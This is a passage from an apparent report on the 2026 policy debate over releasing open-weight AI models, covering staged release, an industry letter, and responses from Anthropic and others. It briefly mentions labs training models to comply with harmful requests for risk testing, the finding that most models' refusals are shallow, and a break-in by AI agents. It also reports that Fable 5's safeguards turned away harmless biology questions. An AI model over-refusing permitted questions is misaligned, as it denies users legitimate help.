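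Thinking Machines did not need the full sequence to justify publishing its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It commissioned tests from four outside organisations and, like OpenAI, trained versions that would comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the models added no material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. It also considered whether they were easier to use or adapt than their rivals, since that could put an existing capability within reach of more people. This is still an argument from marginal risk, and the company accepts that it will not be enough once its models approach the frontier.

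Thinking Machines has not yet answered the hardest questions about its proposal, which are what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what would make it stop, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. The stages also have to move quickly. If Anthropic was right in June that rivals would catch up in 6 to 12 months, a two-year sequence would end long after someone else had published an equivalent model.

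### The case for open weights

In July 2026, much of the technology industry argued that restricting open weights was the greater danger. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the text of a public letter dated July 24. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the early signatories, and that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they mostly sell closed models. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

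The signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let a small business, university or public agency build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. They also argue that users cannot be locked in to one supplier, and that competition lowers prices and spreads the gains. These are the yearly benefits in the example, and if they are large enough, releasing now is better than waiting. At 17 units a year instead of 10, this would be true even if nobody could undo any of the loss of 200.

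They also argue that openness can make AI safer. Outsiders cannot see how a closed model fails, and thieves can steal its weights. If everyone depends on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. Many independent researchers can examine an open model and repair its weaknesses. Thinking Machines supports part of this argument with examples, such as the discovery of how shallow most models' refusals are, which researchers made by studying open weights directly.

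Closed models' safeguards can also hinder the people they are meant to protect, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in by AI agents in July. Anthropic admits that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal at launch and diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Vetting reduces this problem for organisations that apply in time, but it is less useful to a small company that discovers an attack and needs help immediately.

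The Next Web argued that restricting a capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules, and noted that Anthropic had made much the same complaint about the government's order in June. Anthropic had used a marginal-risk argument to defend a closed model, saying that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the capability that worried officials.

The signatories concede that a release is hard to reverse, but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. In Anthropic's July 27 response, Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter and said that his company had never called for a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he feared that in biology a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. He wants mandatory safety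 tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The two sides are closer than the argument over signatures suggested. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, the founder of Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, firmly supports open weights. He would still let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make a catastrophe much easier to cause, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. In July he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he expected one eventually would.

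They differ more on what evidence should come first. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This suits a hosted model, because its owner can change or withdraw it when the harm appears. For released weights, a demonstrated harm would come too late to affect the decision to release them, and could only inform the decision about the next model.
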